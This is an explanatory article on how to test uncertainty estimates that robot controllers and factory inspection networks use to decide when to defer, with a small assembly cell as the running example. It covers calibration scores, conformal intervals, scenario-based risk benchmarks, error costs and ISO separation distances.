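# Testing uncertainty estimates for safety in robotics and manufacturing

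## What an uncertainty estimate is and what a test of it measures

An uncertainty estimate is a number, interval or set that comes with a model's answer and indicates how large the error could be. The model might locate a part, tell sound castings from cracked ones or plan a robot's next movement. Robots and factory inspection systems increasingly act on these estimates. A controller compares the estimate with a threshold, then either lets the machine carry on or declines the case (a deferral) and passes it to a safer fallback, such as a stop, a slower motion or a check by a person. Testing an estimate means finding out whether it is good enough to base the choice between continuing and deferring on.

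A small assembly cell illustrates most of the difficulties. An arm picks parts from a tray and inserts them into a housing. A worker at the same bench refills the tray and occasionally reaches in to straighten a part. A camera photographs each finished assembly, and a neural network classifies it as sound or defective. The cell needs uncertainty estimates in two places. The arm's controller needs an estimate of how precisely the vision system has located the hole, and an indication of whether the current episode (one attempt, from pick to release) is going wrong. The inspection station needs estimates to select which verdicts a person should check. The consequences of errors differ greatly. A defective assembly that the inspection misses reaches a customer, while an arm that keeps moving with a hand in the way can break fingers.

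### Where the doubt comes from and what form it takes

*The Role of Predictive Uncertainty and Diversity in Embodied AI* (Senanayake, 2024) sorts the sources of a robot's uncertainty into five groups, all of which are present in the cell. Sensors make errors and actuators wear. Engineers shrink models to fit the onboard computer, which makes them less accurate. The gripper blocks the camera's view of the hole. The worker and the tray move. Eventually the robot encounters something that was not in its training data, such as a housing from a new supplier. Grasping adds uncertainty about the part's mass, friction and stiffness, and about its exact pose if it comes off a conveyor or out of someone's hand.

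Statisticians divide uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty is noise, such as the slight differences in position across ten photographs of the same hole, and more training data won't reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge, which more data does reduce. The line between them is less firm than the names suggest. Senanayake calls randomness a "comfort term" for what people haven't been able to model or haven't tried to. Glare on a housing, for example, is noise only until someone gives the model the lamp's position. The distinction still matters for testing because noise shows up in any decent sample of ordinary cases, while lack of knowledge shows up only if the test includes something unfamiliar.

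The estimate can take several forms. The camera's network may attach a probability to its verdict ("defective, 0.97"). The vision system may give an interval for the hole's position, say 41.30 mm plus or minus 0.24. A classifier may return a set of labels it cannot rule out, such as {sound, scratched}. Or the software may produce an alarm score, a number that rises as an episode looks less like the ones in the training data. An alarm score has no unit and does not indicate when to raise an alarm until someone picks a threshold. A tester can compare a probability with observed frequencies, but can check only whether an alarm score ranks bad episodes above good ones.

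Doubt about one case is different from doubt about the system, though the two are easily confused. "There is a 2% chance that this insertion will jam" is about a single insertion. "This arm jams on 2% of insertions" is about all the arm's future insertions together, and is equally true just before a jam and just before a clean insertion. If engineers watch 1,000 insertions and 20 of them jam, the 95% confidence interval for the long-run rate runs from roughly 1.2% to 3.1%, and further trials would narrow it. Repeated trials can't settle whether a particular insertion will jam, because that housing, with that sliver of metal in the hole, occurs only once.

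An estimate is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, nine in ten of the predictions given a 90% probability should come true. A calibrated system's average stated chance of failure therefore equals its actual failure rate. But if 2% of insertions fail, a system that assigns every insertion a 2% chance of failure is also calibrated, and the controller has no reason to stop at one insertion rather than another.

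### How a system produces an estimate

The most common estimate requires no extra computation, because the classifier already produces it. A classifying network ends with one raw score per class, and the softmax function turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to one by raising *e* to each score and dividing by the total. Raw scores of 3 for "sound" and 1 for "defective" become 0.88 and 0.12. These look like probabilities, but softmax doesn't ensure that 88% of the cases given 0.88 for "sound" are in fact sound. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, warn against taking such numbers at face value. Engineers often correct them by temperature scaling, which divides the raw scores by a constant fitted on held-out cases. With a constant of 2, the 0.88 falls to 0.73.

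An ensemble is several networks trained separately from different random starting weights. Each network processes the same image, and the spread of their answers is the uncertainty estimate. If five networks place the hole within 0.02 mm of one another, the spread is small; if their answers scatter over a millimetre, the image is probably unlike the training images. Dropout sampling gets a similar spread from a single network by running it many times with a different random fraction of its neurons switched off each time. This avoids training extra networks, though Senanayake regards it as a rather weak approximation to a full probabilistic treatment. Both methods measure disagreement, so the spread can be small even when the answer is wrong, because networks that learned from the same images can all make the same mistake.

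Conformal prediction works on top of any of these methods. It compares the method's output with the truth on held-out cases, then sets a threshold or an interval width that keeps the error rate below a chosen level, provided that new cases resemble the held-out ones.

### Split conformal prediction on nine housings

The usual version, split conformal prediction, keeps the held-out cases apart from the training data. Suppose that engineers measure the true hole position on nine housings that played no part in training, and compare it with the vision system's prediction. In order of size, the nine errors are 0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.19, 0.24 and 0.41 mm. The engineers want intervals that contain the true position 80% of the time. With $n$ held-out cases and a permitted error rate $\alpha$, the rule is to take the error at rank

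$$\lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$$

counting from the smallest, where the brackets mean rounding up. Here that is 0.8 × 10 = 8, and the eighth error is 0.24 mm. Every later prediction gets the interval plus or minus 0.24 mm, so a predicted position of 41.30 mm becomes the range from 41.06 to 41.54.

The proof compares the nine old errors with the still unknown error on the next housing. If the ten cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they might have arrived is equally likely, then the new error is equally likely to take any rank from smallest to largest. The interval fails only if the new error ranks ninth or tenth, which happens two times in ten, leaving ties aside. The $n+1$ comes from counting the new case along with the nine old ones. A target of 95% would require rank 9.5, rounded up to 10, but there is no tenth held-out error. The interval would then have to be infinitely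 wide, and the engineers would need at least nineteen housings to get a finite one.

Exchangeability is the assumption that lets an assessment made on held-out cases transfer to future ones (*Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*, 2023). The transfer holds even if the model is very bad, and whatever the shape of its errors, but a bad model produces wide prediction intervals because its held-out errors are large. The cases don't have to be independent either. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) point out in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that random draws without replacement from one finite batch are also exchangeable.

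The same method works for other kinds of estimate. If the engineers divide each held-out error by the ensemble's spread on that housing before sorting, they get a multiplier for the spread instead of a fixed width. With a multiplier of 2.5, a spread of 0.04 mm gives plus or minus 0.10 mm, and a spread of 0.20 mm gives plus or minus 0.50 mm. For the camera's verdicts, the engineers use the held-out cases to calculate a minimum softmax output, and the prediction set contains every label that reaches it. If the minimum is 0.10, the assembly with 0.88 for "sound" and 0.12 for "defective" gets both labels, and the sensible response is to defer.

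The promised 80% is an average, however, so the intervals can be wrong much more often for some groups of parts. Angelopoulos and Bates give an example in which prediction sets always contain the truth for 90% of a population and never for the other 10%. The sets still meet a 90% target. In the cell, the smaller group could be the black-coated housings, and the arm would have a wrong interval for all of them. The guarantee also averages over which housings happened to be in the held-out sample. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the exact distribution of coverage for independent draws. With nine held-out housings and an 80% target, there is about one chance in five that the engineers' intervals will contain the truth less than 70% of the time. Coverage varies less with a larger sample. For 1,000 held-out cases and a 90% target, Angelopoulos and Bates put the usual range at 88% to 92%.

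### When new cases stop resembling the old

Exchangeability fails whenever the order of the cases carries information, as it usually does in a factory. Gripper pads wear, for example, so errors are larger in week thirty than in week one. Frames within an episode also depend on earlier frames, since a part that is slipping at frame 199 is still slipping at frame 200. A threshold that must hold over a whole episode therefore needs a different construction. *Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* (2022) gives a guarantee without assuming exchangeability, but the guaranteed level falls from $1-\alpha$ to $1-\alpha-\eta$, so the guarantee is useful only if the slack $\eta$ is small.

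A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a system was built on and those it meets in use. Senanayake gives the example of an autonomous car trained only in Arizona and then sent to snowy Boston, and cites an experimental comparison by Ovadia and colleagues in which the quality of uncertainty estimates fell as the data shifted. Researchers who want to test for this generally have to create the shift themselves, for example by adding noise to images, dimming the lamps by a set amount or swapping one object for another. Such a curated shift takes little effort to produce and can be repeated, which lets two laboratories compare results. Deployed conditions, by contrast, are the mix of cases that the cell meets in its actual work, at their actual frequencies. That mix might include a film of oil on the lens on Monday mornings, a worker with reflective sleeves, and a batch of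 housings with burrs.

How often each condition appears in a test matters as much as which conditions appear. Suppose the camera misjudges 1% of ordinary assemblies and 20% of those with glare. A benchmark in which half the images have glare gives an error rate of 10.5%. On a line where glare affects one assembly in 200, the rate is 1.1%. Both figures are correct, but only the second describes the cell, and a threshold tuned on the benchmark would probably send far too many sound assemblies to the worker. It is worse for a benchmark to underrepresent a condition or omit it. A benchmark includes the oily lens only if its makers thought of it, and a high score on the shifts they included is very little evidence of performance on the ones they left out.

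### The usual scores

Most published tests use a few scores, three of which can be computed from ten inspected assemblies. The confidence in the table is the network's softmax output for the class it predicted.

| Assembly | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Verdict | right | right | wrong | right | right | right | right | right | right | wrong |

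Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far confidence departs from accuracy. The tester sorts the cases into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the share of right verdicts in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of cases:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

With one bin from 0.6 to 0.8 and another from 0.8 to 1.0, the upper five assemblies have an average confidence of 0.96 and an accuracy of 0.80, a gap of 0.16. The lower five have an average confidence of 0.70 and an accuracy of 0.80, a gap of 0.10. The ECE is 0.13. With all ten in a single bin, the average confidence is 0.83 and the accuracy is 0.80, so the ECE drops to 0.03. The network is overconfident on the upper five and underconfident on the lower five, and these errors cancel in the wide bin. *Noisy-Label Calibration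 with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) also mentions this danger.

Narrow bins have the opposite problem, because many of them hold one case or none. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) adds that the expected calibration error (ECE) of an unchanged model falls as the test set grows, so ECEs from test sets of different sizes are not comparable. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct an extreme case in which every forecast is very close to one half, although each outcome is certain in advance. With two bins, the ECE is almost zero, but the true value, computed without bins, is one half.

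A classifier can have a perfect ECE and still be useless. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) describes one that labels every picture "cat" with confidence 0.7, in a dataset where 70% of the pictures show cats. Its ECE is zero. Similarly, if 97% of the cell's assemblies are sound, a camera that labels every assembly "sound" with confidence 0.97 also has an ECE of zero, but it never finds a defect.

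The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) measures ranking, so it would show that the camera's confidence does not separate right verdicts from wrong ones. The curve plots, for every possible threshold, the share of wrong verdicts that the threshold catches against the share of right verdicts that it flags needlessly. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong verdict has lower confidence than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half. A score of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5, which the constant camera gets, means no better than chance. The table has two wrong verdicts and eight right ones, which make sixteen pairs. The wrong verdict on assembly 10 has lower confidence than all eight right verdicts, and the one on assembly 3 has lower confidence than only two of them, so the AUROC is 10/16, or 0.625. Halving every confidence would ruin the calibration but leave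 the AUROC unchanged, because the ranking would stay the same.

For intervals, the basic score is interval coverage, the share of cases in which the true value lies inside the stated interval. If the hole falls within the stated plus or minus 0.24 mm on eight of the next ten housings, the interval coverage is 80%. Coverage should be reported with the interval width, here 0.48 mm, because intervals of plus or minus 5 mm would contain the true value every time but be too wide to guide a pin into a hole. Adding the average width is still not quite enough. A method could achieve exactly 80% coverage by giving an infinite interval on a random 80% of housings and an empty one on the rest, using no information about the holes. Angelopoulos and Bates therefore want testers to check that the wide intervals fall on the hard cases.

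Error against answer rate is the measure closest to how the cell works. The answer rate is the share of cases that the system handles itself instead of deferring. Many papers also call this "coverage", which can be confused with the coverage of intervals. The tester lowers the answer rate step by step, deferring the least confident cases first, and records the error rate among those that remain. When the camera answers all ten cases, 20% of its verdicts are wrong. When it defers assembly 10, one verdict in nine is wrong, about 11%. At an answer rate of 50%, the error rate is back at 20%. At 30%, the worker checks seven of the ten assemblies, and the network's error rate on the other three is 33%, higher than it was on all ten. The error rate rises because the network is confident in its wrong verdict on assembly 3, so that mistake remains while correct verdicts are deferred.

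All of these scores are averages that give every case the same weight. Suppose engineers record 10,000 episodes in the cell, of which 100 go wrong. In 99 of those, the alarm score rises above that of every good episode, and the arm stops. In the last one, a worker's gloved hand is between the part and the housing. The training images contained no glove of that colour, the vision system takes it for part of the housing with a confidence of 0.99, and the arm keeps pressing. This is a missed hazard, a dangerous case in which the system did not defer, or deferred too late to prevent harm. It changes the ECE by about 0.0001 at most. *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) likewise notes that a wildly wrong prediction may hardly affect the score. The AUROC is 0.99. Intervals with a 90% target are allowed to miss 1,000 times in 10,000. If the system answers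 in 95% of episodes, one of those 9,500 goes wrong. These results are excellent, yet the system gave no warning before the only injury. What would a test have to contain, and how would it have to weigh cases, for that one episode to decide the outcome?

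## What surveys and roadmaps say is missing

Five recent surveys and research agendas from robotics, safety engineering and manufacturing discuss related problems but don't answer that question. They call for better safety tests and better uncertainty estimates, but mostly treat these as separate problems. None of them describes a test of uncertainty estimates in enough detail for anyone to run it, which would require at least a data set, a score and a number of trials.

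Three of the five call for new benchmarks. The most detailed call is in *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), by the National Academies, which advise the US government. According to its research agenda, few public data sets exist for safety-critical systems, and those serve very few applications. *Science of Safe AI* (2025) reports on a workshop that Rajeev Alur organised at the University of Pennsylvania for holders of US National Science Foundation grants and other safety researchers. The participants proposed competitions or benchmarks with a variety of safety problems and metrics. They listed quantifying the uncertainty of predictions and designing comprehensive safety benchmarks as research problems, but did not connect the two.

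The third call comes from *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026), which discusses robots that follow open-ended instructions. It calls for benchmarks of common-sense rules, such as not leaving a blanket on a space heater, and for safety metrics graded by severity. It discusses uncertainty separately as an open problem, but doesn't name a missing benchmark for it. The other two documents also list uncertainty as an open problem, but don't call for new benchmarks of any kind. *Machine learning for metrology in manufacturing* (Lanza, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) reviews machine-learning methods for measuring parts and calls for wider standards. *Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Khan, Beena and colleagues, 2026) surveys 186 studies of machines in which software senses and steers a physical process, and calls for researchers to report results in comparable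 metrics.

| Source | Data | Score | Number of trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Academies | Scenarios, each with the severity of possible harm | Risk below a tolerance, for a range of scenario frequencies | None |
| *Science of Safe AI* | Varied, realistic and changing problems | Several metrics, none chosen | None |
| Sinha and colleagues | Question sets, simulation and limited hardware trials | Metrics graded by severity, without the grades | None |
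| Khan and colleagues | None | Calibration, risk bounds, violated safety margins, performance of monitors | None, but confidence intervals |
| Lanza and colleagues | None, but measurements traceable to a reference | A standardised statement of uncertainty | None |

### A benchmark made of scenarios

The National Academies want each data set to divide its task into scenarios and to put a number on the harm that could result in each. The benchmark would also include a range of frequencies with which the scenarios might occur. A system passes if its risk, meaning probability times harm, stays below a tolerance for every set of frequencies in the range. One way to write the condition is

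$$R(p) = \sum_s p_s\, f_s\, h_s \le \tau \quad \text{for every allowed } p$$

where $p_s$ is the share of episodes that belong to scenario $s$, $f_s$ is the chance of harm in such an episode, $h_s$ is the severity of that harm and $\tau$ is the tolerance.

For the assembly cell, three scenarios might look like this. The numbers are illustrative, and one unit of severity is one scrapped housing.

| Scenario | Severity | Chance of harm | Share in a usual week | Share in a training week |
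|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear bench | 1 | 0.5% | 97.9% | 97.0% |
| Burred housing | 4 | 5% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Hand in reach | 5,000 | 1% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

About 0.6% of episodes end in some harm in both weeks, but the risk is 0.06 in the usual week and 0.51 in the training week, when a new worker reaches in ten times as often. The cell fails because the training week's risk exceeds the tolerance of 0.1, although it would pass on the usual week alone. Hands account for 85% of the risk even in the usual week. Under this score, unlike the ECE or the AUROC, a single injury can outweigh thousands of clean insertions.

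However, the design is incomplete as a test of uncertainty estimates. It has no penalty for stopping, so an arm that defers in every episode has zero risk and passes, unless the benchmark's makers count lost production as a harm. It also doesn't involve the estimate directly, so an arm that always moves very slowly might pass without producing one.

The National Academies' description omits the number of trials, which matters most for the scenario with the highest severity. In the usual week, 10,000 recorded episodes would include about ten with a hand in reach. If the true chance of harm in those episodes were 10% instead of 1%, the cell would be far over the tolerance. Yet all ten would still end without harm about one time in three, so a tester who followed the description exactly could pass a dangerous cell.

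Choosing the range of frequencies is also hard. If the range includes a week in which a hand is always in reach, the cell's risk is 50, and almost no moving arm could pass. If it includes only what happened last year, the test offers no protection against a new work schedule. The National Academies list as an open question whether anyone can analyse a task well enough to bound the distribution shift a system will meet. They also warn that a single model built to withstand every distribution may be extremely conservative and perform poorly.

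Their request does include some uncertainty estimates. They want benchmarks for five kinds of component, including novelty detectors, which look for inputs unlike the training data, and detectors that recognise when a system has left the conditions it was designed for. Either could supply the alarm score that stops the arm. This is the closest thing in the five documents to a call for a benchmark of uncertainty estimates, but it doesn't include a rule for scoring an alarm.

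Elsewhere in the same agenda, the National Academies treat calibration as a problem of method. They want engineers to calibrate estimates to the conditions after deployment. Simple corrections such as temperature scaling need little data, and engineers can keep adjusting them during operation if the true outcomes become known. A self-driving car's sensors can record within seconds where a pedestrian went. In the assembly cell, engineers would also learn quickly whether the arm had inserted a pin, but they might learn of a defect the camera missed only when a customer complains, if at all. The National Academies describe current calibration as ad hoc for more complicated estimates, such as a joint forecast of several paths.

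### Rare and dangerous cases

A scenario-based benchmark needs examples of dangerous scenarios, and robot data sets contain few. Sinha and colleagues observe that most data collection focuses on experts completing the task successfully. A data set with failures and dangerous events would be more useful, but gathering it may endanger people and robots. Training robots by trial and error on real hardware is expensive and also produces few of the rare events that may matter most.

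They therefore argue that evidence of a robot's safety has to rely on offline evaluation, since testing safety in the real world is "unsafe by definition". That seems too strong for the assembly cell, where engineers could put a rubber hand between the part and the housing hundreds of times, with different gloves and lighting, without injuring anyone. But they would be testing only the hazards they had thought of, which might not have included the glove colour behind the injury in the earlier example.

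Simulation shares this weakness. Sinha and colleagues see promise in world models, which are learned simulators that generate what a robot would see after each action, but these models are poor at predicting events absent from their training data. If the same images trained both the simulator and the vision system, the glove may be missing from both. Khan and colleagues also cite work by Biagiola and others in which different simulators gave different results for identical tests of automated driving. A benchmark run in simulation would therefore need some real episodes to show which simulator is accurate. Sinha and colleagues want statistical methods that combine many imperfect offline tests with a few real ones.

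Participants in the *Science of Safe AI* workshop raised a related problem with statistical guarantees. A guarantee that holds with high probability still leaves room for rare events, and it can fail when the inputs shift. The participants also criticized ordinary testing, because people often have to label the data by hand, there is no good measure of how many relevant situations a test covers, and the test may not resemble the setting where the system will work. They proposed realistic testbeds and benchmarks that change over time, but did not settle how to choose the changes. Changing a benchmark also makes its results harder to compare from year to year.

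Both safety documents criticize the use of curated shifts. Researchers often test whether a vision model withstands small, mathematically bounded changes to the pixels, but *Science of Safe AI* says the disturbances that matter in practice come from rain, fog or alterations to the scene. The National Academies add that simple image changes often cannot describe a real shift such as a change in the weather. An oily film on the cell's camera lens is another such shift, since it blurs parts of the image, scatters the lamp's light and gets worse during the morning.

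About half of the 186 studies that Khan and colleagues surveyed deal with uncertainty over safety, specifications or testing. Only 24 deal with the data that a system uses, including shifts in its distribution, and four of those concern industrial processes and three concern robots. Sixteen studies address whether results from design or simulation still hold after deployment, and twelve address whether the tested scenarios include the ones that matter. The studies come mainly from software engineering journals and conferences, so these counts may understate the work of roboticists and metrologists. More worryingly for test design, the survey also found that researchers who acknowledge distribution shifts or the move from simulation to deployment usually propose something general, such as more testing, without a measurable criterion for when the test evidence still applies.

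### What robotics and metrology mean by uncertainty

Roboticists want an uncertainty estimate to help a robot "know when it doesn't know", as Sinha and colleagues put it. They divide the difficulty into calibration, in the sense used so far, task relevance and what they call actionable uncertainty. Uncertainty is task-relevant if it concerns something that affects the task. The arm can carry on if the cell's vision system can't distinguish a dark grey housing from a black one, but it should stop if the system can't distinguish a hole from a shadow. An estimate is actionable if it helps the robot choose a response, such as withdrawing, asking a person or taking another look.

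The common scores test very little of this. The ECE would count doubt about colour the same as doubt about the hole, and the AUROC doesn't measure whether stopping was the right response. Sinha and colleagues also expect that uncertainty alone will miss some dangerous situations, and that too many deferrals will overwhelm the people who handle them. A test based on their three challenges would therefore have to follow a case from the estimate to the robot's response and its result. They don't describe such a test, and their passage on evaluation doesn't discuss uncertainty estimates separately.

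Large models make the problem harder. An ensemble of five small networks takes little compute, but Sinha and colleagues consider ensembles computationally infeasible for the largest robot models. Developers also rarely have access to all the training data when someone else has trained a model on internet data, so they can't easily tell which inputs differ from that data. Sinha and colleagues see more promise in conformal prediction, which doesn't require access to the training data but still depends on exchangeability.

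Metrology, the science of measurement, has an older and narrower definition. Lanza and colleagues take theirs from the international vocabulary of the field, in which measurement uncertainty describes the spread of values that one could reasonably attribute to the quantity measured. An engineer usually works it out from causes, following an international guide known as the GUM. If $f$ is the formula that turns inputs $x_i$ into a result $y$, and $u(x_i)$ is the uncertainty of each input, then for independent inputs the combined uncertainty is

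$$u_c(y) = \sqrt{\sum_i \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\, u(x_i)\right)^2}$$

The derivative shows how strongly an error in that input affects the result. If the camera's pixel size contributes 0.03 mm to the uncertainty of the hole's position and a slight tilt of the housing contributes 0.04 mm, the combined uncertainty is 0.05 mm. Doubling it gives an interval of plus or minus 0.10 mm, which should contain the true position about 95% of the time if the errors are roughly normal and the list of causes is complete.

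In the conformal example, five of the nine housings have errors larger than 0.10 mm, so the list of causes must be incomplete. Perhaps the network also makes mistakes on shiny surfaces. Conformal prediction would have given the engineers a wide enough interval without any list of causes, but it treats the reference measurement as the truth. If the instrument that measured the nine reference positions was itself off by 0.05 mm, the intervals would contain that instrument's readings 80% of the time, but the engineers would not know how often they contained the hole's actual position. Lanza and colleagues similarly criticise most machine learning models for treating their training data as free of error.

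Metrologists guard against this with traceability, a documented, unbroken chain of comparisons that links a reading to an agreed reference. They call each comparison a calibration, but the word can also mean the agreement of probabilities with frequencies. A camera can have a calibration certificate while its network's stated probabilities are badly wrong. A plant manager comparing two suppliers' brochures may find "calibrated" used for the lens in one and for the probabilities in the other.

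Lanza and colleagues point out that the metrological definition doesn't apply to the verdict "sound" or "defective", because a label is not a quantity with a spread of values. The GUM applies in principle to the cell's other estimate, the position of the hole, though conformal intervals and ensembles are still outside its formal scope. For the camera's verdict, engineers have to use error rates and similar scores, which are not traceable. The German guideline VDA 5.3 sets error rates for classifiers, ideally checked on real or simulated samples, and allows simpler validation where the risk is low.

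Lanza and colleagues do mention one recommended sample size. A supplement to the GUM recommends a million random draws for a 95% interval when engineers simulate the effects of the causes instead of using the formula. But the simulation includes only the causes that the engineers entered, so even a million draws would not reveal the problem with shiny surfaces that was found with just nine real housings.

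### Whether one benchmark could serve every site

Some of the same experts give reasons to doubt that a universal benchmark is the right aim. The workshop participants agreed that safety depends on context. In their example, a robot that spills water does less harm in a laboratory than in the home of a person who needs assistance. Sinha and colleagues make the same point with the example of a robot switching off a building's electricity, which is safe only during scheduled maintenance. The National Academies conclude that general performance metrics are usually not enough to evaluate safety, and ask for metrics tied to particular tasks and operating scenarios.

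The objection has merit because the ranking of two systems can reverse from one site to another. Suppose two alarm systems watch the same 10,000 episodes. System A misses two hazards and makes 50 false stops, while system B misses six hazards and makes ten false stops. At an open bench, where a missed hazard can injure someone, a plant might count each miss as 5,000 false stops. The total is then 10,050 for system A and 30,010 for system B, so A is better. Behind a locked fence, where the worst outcome is a broken part, a plant might count each miss as five false stops. The totals are then 60 for A and 40 for B, so B is better. A leaderboard with a single score would therefore rank the wrong system first for one of the two plants.

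This rules out a single ranking for everyone, but plants can still use shared data. If a benchmark reports missed hazards and false stops separately for each scenario, each plant can weigh them by how serious each error is and how often each scenario occurs there. The National Academies' design would also allow this, since it separates the chance of harm in a scenario from how often the scenario occurs. The workshop participants cited the dependence on context as a reason to build a common collection of problems and metrics.

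Such reweighting works only if the chance of harm within a scenario is the same at the new site. It may not be, because "hand in reach" can mean a bare hand at one plant and a reflective glove at another. The arm's behaviour can also change which situations it gets into. Published results could still help a plant discard methods that do badly in every scenario. But a plant whose workers wear gloves can't get results for gloved hands by reweighting results for bare ones, so it would have to run those trials itself.

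## Naming the decision, the hazard and the cost of each error

Before anyone tests an uncertainty estimate, the plant should write down which decision depends on it and what happens if that decision is wrong. A table with one row per decision is enough. The table for the assembly cell has three rows, and its prices are illustrative.

| Decision | Estimate | Fallback | Cost of a missed hazard | Cost of a false stop |
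|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the arm moving near the worker | Position of the nearest hand, with an error bound | Slow down, or stop and back off | Crushed fingers, no price | 8 seconds of production, €0.50 |
| Push the part into the housing | Interval for the hole's position | Withdraw and take another picture | Scrapped housing, €12 | 2 seconds of production, €0.10 |
| Pass the finished assembly | Probability of a defect | Check by the worker | Defective assembly reaches a customer, €400 | One needless check, €2 |

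The fallback needs its own column because deferring isn't always safe. An arm that freezes while pressing a hand against the housing keeps the hand trapped, so it has to back off as well as stop. A human check can also fail. If the worker overlooks one defect in five, checking a defective assembly saves only €320 of the €400 on average.

The prices in the last row determine when to defer to the worker. A check costs €2 whether or not the assembly is sound, so with a perfect inspector it pays whenever the chance of a defect exceeds 2/400, or 0.5%. With the worker who overlooks one defect in five, the threshold is 2/320, about 0.6%. The camera's probabilities therefore have to be accurate near these thresholds. If the camera reports a 30% chance of a defect, it hardly matters whether the true chance is 20% or 40%, because the worker checks the assembly either way.

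### Finding the hazards and rating them

The hazards should come from the risk assessment that robot safety standards already require. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, compare the 2011 and 2025 editions of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots. The new edition of its first part, which is for robot makers, extends to "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The worker who reaches in to straighten a part may be breaking a rule, but this is foreseeable, so it belongs in the table. The standard also treats a bare robot as partly completed machinery. The robot's maker can't fill in the table alone, since many hazards depend on the gripper, the parts and the bench that the installer adds.

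Rating the hazards involves judgement. Under ISO's practical guide, ISO/TR 14121-2, assessors assign values to the severity of a harm and to its probability, sometimes in words such as "rare", and combine them into a risk score. Katranis, Plahl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessment for Human-Robot Collaboration Using a Heuristics-based Approach*, object that this is partly subjective. They instead calculate a hazard level from the robot's distance, its speed and how far the person's head is turned away from it. In two recordings of a robot handing over an object, one dangerous and one not, the speed part of the score was almost identical, while the distance part stayed high for much longer in the dangerous one. But they chose to give the head's direction as much weight as distance and speed together, which is also a judgement, and one that is harder to find and dispute than a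 severity rating in a table.

Severity also depends on which part of the body is at risk. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, measured collision forces for a screw-tightening robot arm and compared them with the pain and injury limits in ISO/TS 15066, a specification for robots that share a workspace with people. For their task, the arm could move at up to 100 mm/s near a hand or chest but only 50 mm/s near a head. If the cell's worker sometimes leans in to look at a part, "hand in reach" and "head in reach" need separate rows.

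### Who may set the costs

In its guide on accepting and rejecting measured items, the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM, 2012) calls choices of limits "business or policy decisions" and leaves them to others. The plant can price scrapped housings, lost seconds and customer complaints because it pays for them. The developer of the estimator shouldn't set any of the costs, because it could choose values that favour its own system.

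Injury is harder because the worker suffers it while the plant gains from fewer stops. A figure such as 5,000 scrapped housings for a crushed hand makes the arithmetic possible, but it's hard to see who would be entitled to choose it. The alternative is to fix a tolerated miss rate $\beta$ and then minimise false stops:

$$\min_t F(t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad M(t) \le \beta$$

Here $t$ is the alarm threshold, $M(t)$ is the share of hazardous episodes that the alarm misses and $F(t)$ is the share of harmless episodes in which it stops the system. Suppose the plant tolerates one missed hand in 1,000. It can then compare alarms by their false stops, without putting a price on an injury. If alarm A makes 120 false stops per 10,000 episodes at that miss rate and alarm B makes 300, the plant should choose A.

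A limit on the miss rate still implies a price for a missed hand. Suppose tightening the limit from one miss in 1,000 to one in 2,000 would cause 400 more false stops per 10,000 episodes, at €0.50 each. If a hand is in reach in ten of those episodes, the stricter limit prevents 0.005 misses, so each miss prevented takes 80,000 false stops and costs €40,000. A plant that keeps the looser limit has decided that preventing a missed hand isn't worth €40,000. The tolerated rate should therefore come from a safety standard or a regulator where one exists, and otherwise from a risk assessment in which the workers have a say, rather than from the team that has to meet the production target.

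### The distance between a person and a moving arm

Robot safety engineers already convert uncertainty into a physical distance. Under ISO/TS 15066, a robot that monitors its distance from people must slow down or stop when a person comes closer than the protective separation distance. The specification dates from 2016, and Hartmann and colleagues report that Part 2 of ISO 10218:2025 has absorbed some of it. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring*, give the formula:

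$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

Suppose the cell's arm moves at 1.0 m/s, takes 0.1 s to react and then brakes evenly to a stop in 0.3 s.

| Term | Meaning | Value in the cell |
|---|---|---|
| $S_h$ | Distance the person covers before the arm stands still | 1.6 m/s × 0.4 s = 0.64 m |
| $S_r$ | Distance the arm covers before it starts to brake | 1.0 m/s × 0.1 s = 0.10 m |
| $S_s$ | Distance the arm covers while braking | 0.15 m |
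| $C$ | Distance a body part can intrude before the sensor detects it | 0 m |
| $Z_d$ | Uncertainty of the person's measured position | 0.10 m |
| $Z_r$ | Uncertainty of the arm's measured position | 0.01 m |
| $S_p$ | Total | 1.00 m |

The 1.6 m/s is a standard walking speed. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) gives 2.0 m/s as the standard value for a reaching hand or arm, which would raise the total to 1.16 m. The intrusion distance $C$ matters most for light curtains, rows of parallel beams that trigger a stop when something breaks them. For a light curtain, $C$ is $8(d-14)$ in millimetres, where $d$ is the size of the smallest object it reliably detects, so a curtain with a $d$ of 30 mm adds 128 mm. Bricher and Müller set $C$ to zero for their depth camera because its pixels were fine enough and $Z_d$ already included the depth error.

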